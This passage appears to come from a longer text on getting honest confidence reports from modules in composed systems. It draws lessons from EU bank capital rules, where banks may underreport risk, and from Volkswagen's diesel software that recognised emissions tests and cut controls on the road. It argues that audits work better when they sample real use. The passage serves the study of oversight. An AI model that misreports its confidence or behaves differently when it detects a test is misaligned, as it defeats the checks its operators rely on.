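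Until the end of 2032, an exception in the European rules lets banks use a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for loans to companies without a credit rating, provided that the bank itself puts the chance of default at 0.5% or less. For those loans, the bank's own estimate can lower both its reported total and the floor set for that total.

It's too early to say how well the floor works, since no bank in the European Union has yet faced it at full strength. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a research brief by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, argues that more complex rules are unlikely to make the financial system more stable. Their later review (2025) points to the advantages of a simpler measure, the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of risk. A bank can't lower a leverage ratio requirement by underreporting risk, but it also gets no credit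 for making safer loans. The regulator therefore gives up useful information to avoid false reports, as does an operator who ignores modules' confidence scores altogether.

The floor limits how much one report can change, which is the third view's remedy. The finding that banks with more to gain underreported more fits the fourth view's diagnosis, but the payments that view proposes would have to be enormous to outweigh the capital a bank saves by underreporting. Under a Brier score with a weight of 1, a bank that reports a 1% chance of default instead of the true 1.5% loses only 0.005², or 0.000025, per loan on average. The same problem arises for any module that reports small probabilities of serious events, such as the chance that a robot's path is blocked.

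Bank regulators have two advantages that the operator of a composed system may lack. First, the standard approach gives them a second number for every loan, so they can set the floor as a share of that number. The operator of a specialised module often has no second number to use. Second, banks nearly always gain by misreporting in the same direction, so a limit on one side is enough. A module may gain by raising one candidate's score and lowering another's, so the operator would have to limit scores in both directions.

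### Cars that recognised the test

For many years, a car's official emissions figures came from a laboratory test. The car ran on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. Regulators treated the result as evidence of what the car would emit on the road.

Volkswagen programmed many of its diesel cars to recognise this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software checked signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

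In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road, so road driving alone couldn't explain the other two results.

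Road measurements had shown that Volkswagen's laboratory figures were misleading, but not why, and the company took more than a year to admit the deception. It first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and offered a software update that didn't solve the problem. It disclosed the test-recognising software in September 2015, only after regulators had made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

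More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed them all. The formula for the chance of catching a false report assumes that checks are a random sample of normal use, and the laboratory tests were not. A single trip with portable instruments was enough to show that something was wrong.

The European Union now also requires road tests. New models since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019, have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads with instruments attached. The rules at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU later lowered this to 1.43 times and then, for the newest models, to 1.1 times. Authorities and independent laboratories can also test cars already in use, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare special vehicles for the test.

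Roadside measurements in European cities have found that diesel cars approved under the road test emit much less nitrogen oxide than the previous generation. The new test is a likely reason, though exhaust technology improved at the same time. The road test applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer could still program a car to behave differently outside them. The next European standard, Euro 7, applies to new models from late November 2026 and widens some of these ranges.

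The case supports the second view's reliance on samples, provided the samples come from real use. It counts against any audit that sends a supplier recognisable test questions. It also shows the limits of the first view. The software was part of the car that regulators had approved, so a proof that each car was running the approved software would have been valid for all 11 million cars.

An operator of a composed system is in some respects better placed than the car regulators were. It can sample real requests after the module has answered them, and if it has the weights, it can repeat a request exactly, which nobody can do with a drive through traffic. But anyone with the right instruments can measure exhaust gas without the manufacturer's help, while an operator without the weights can only compare a module's reported confidence with how often the module is right.
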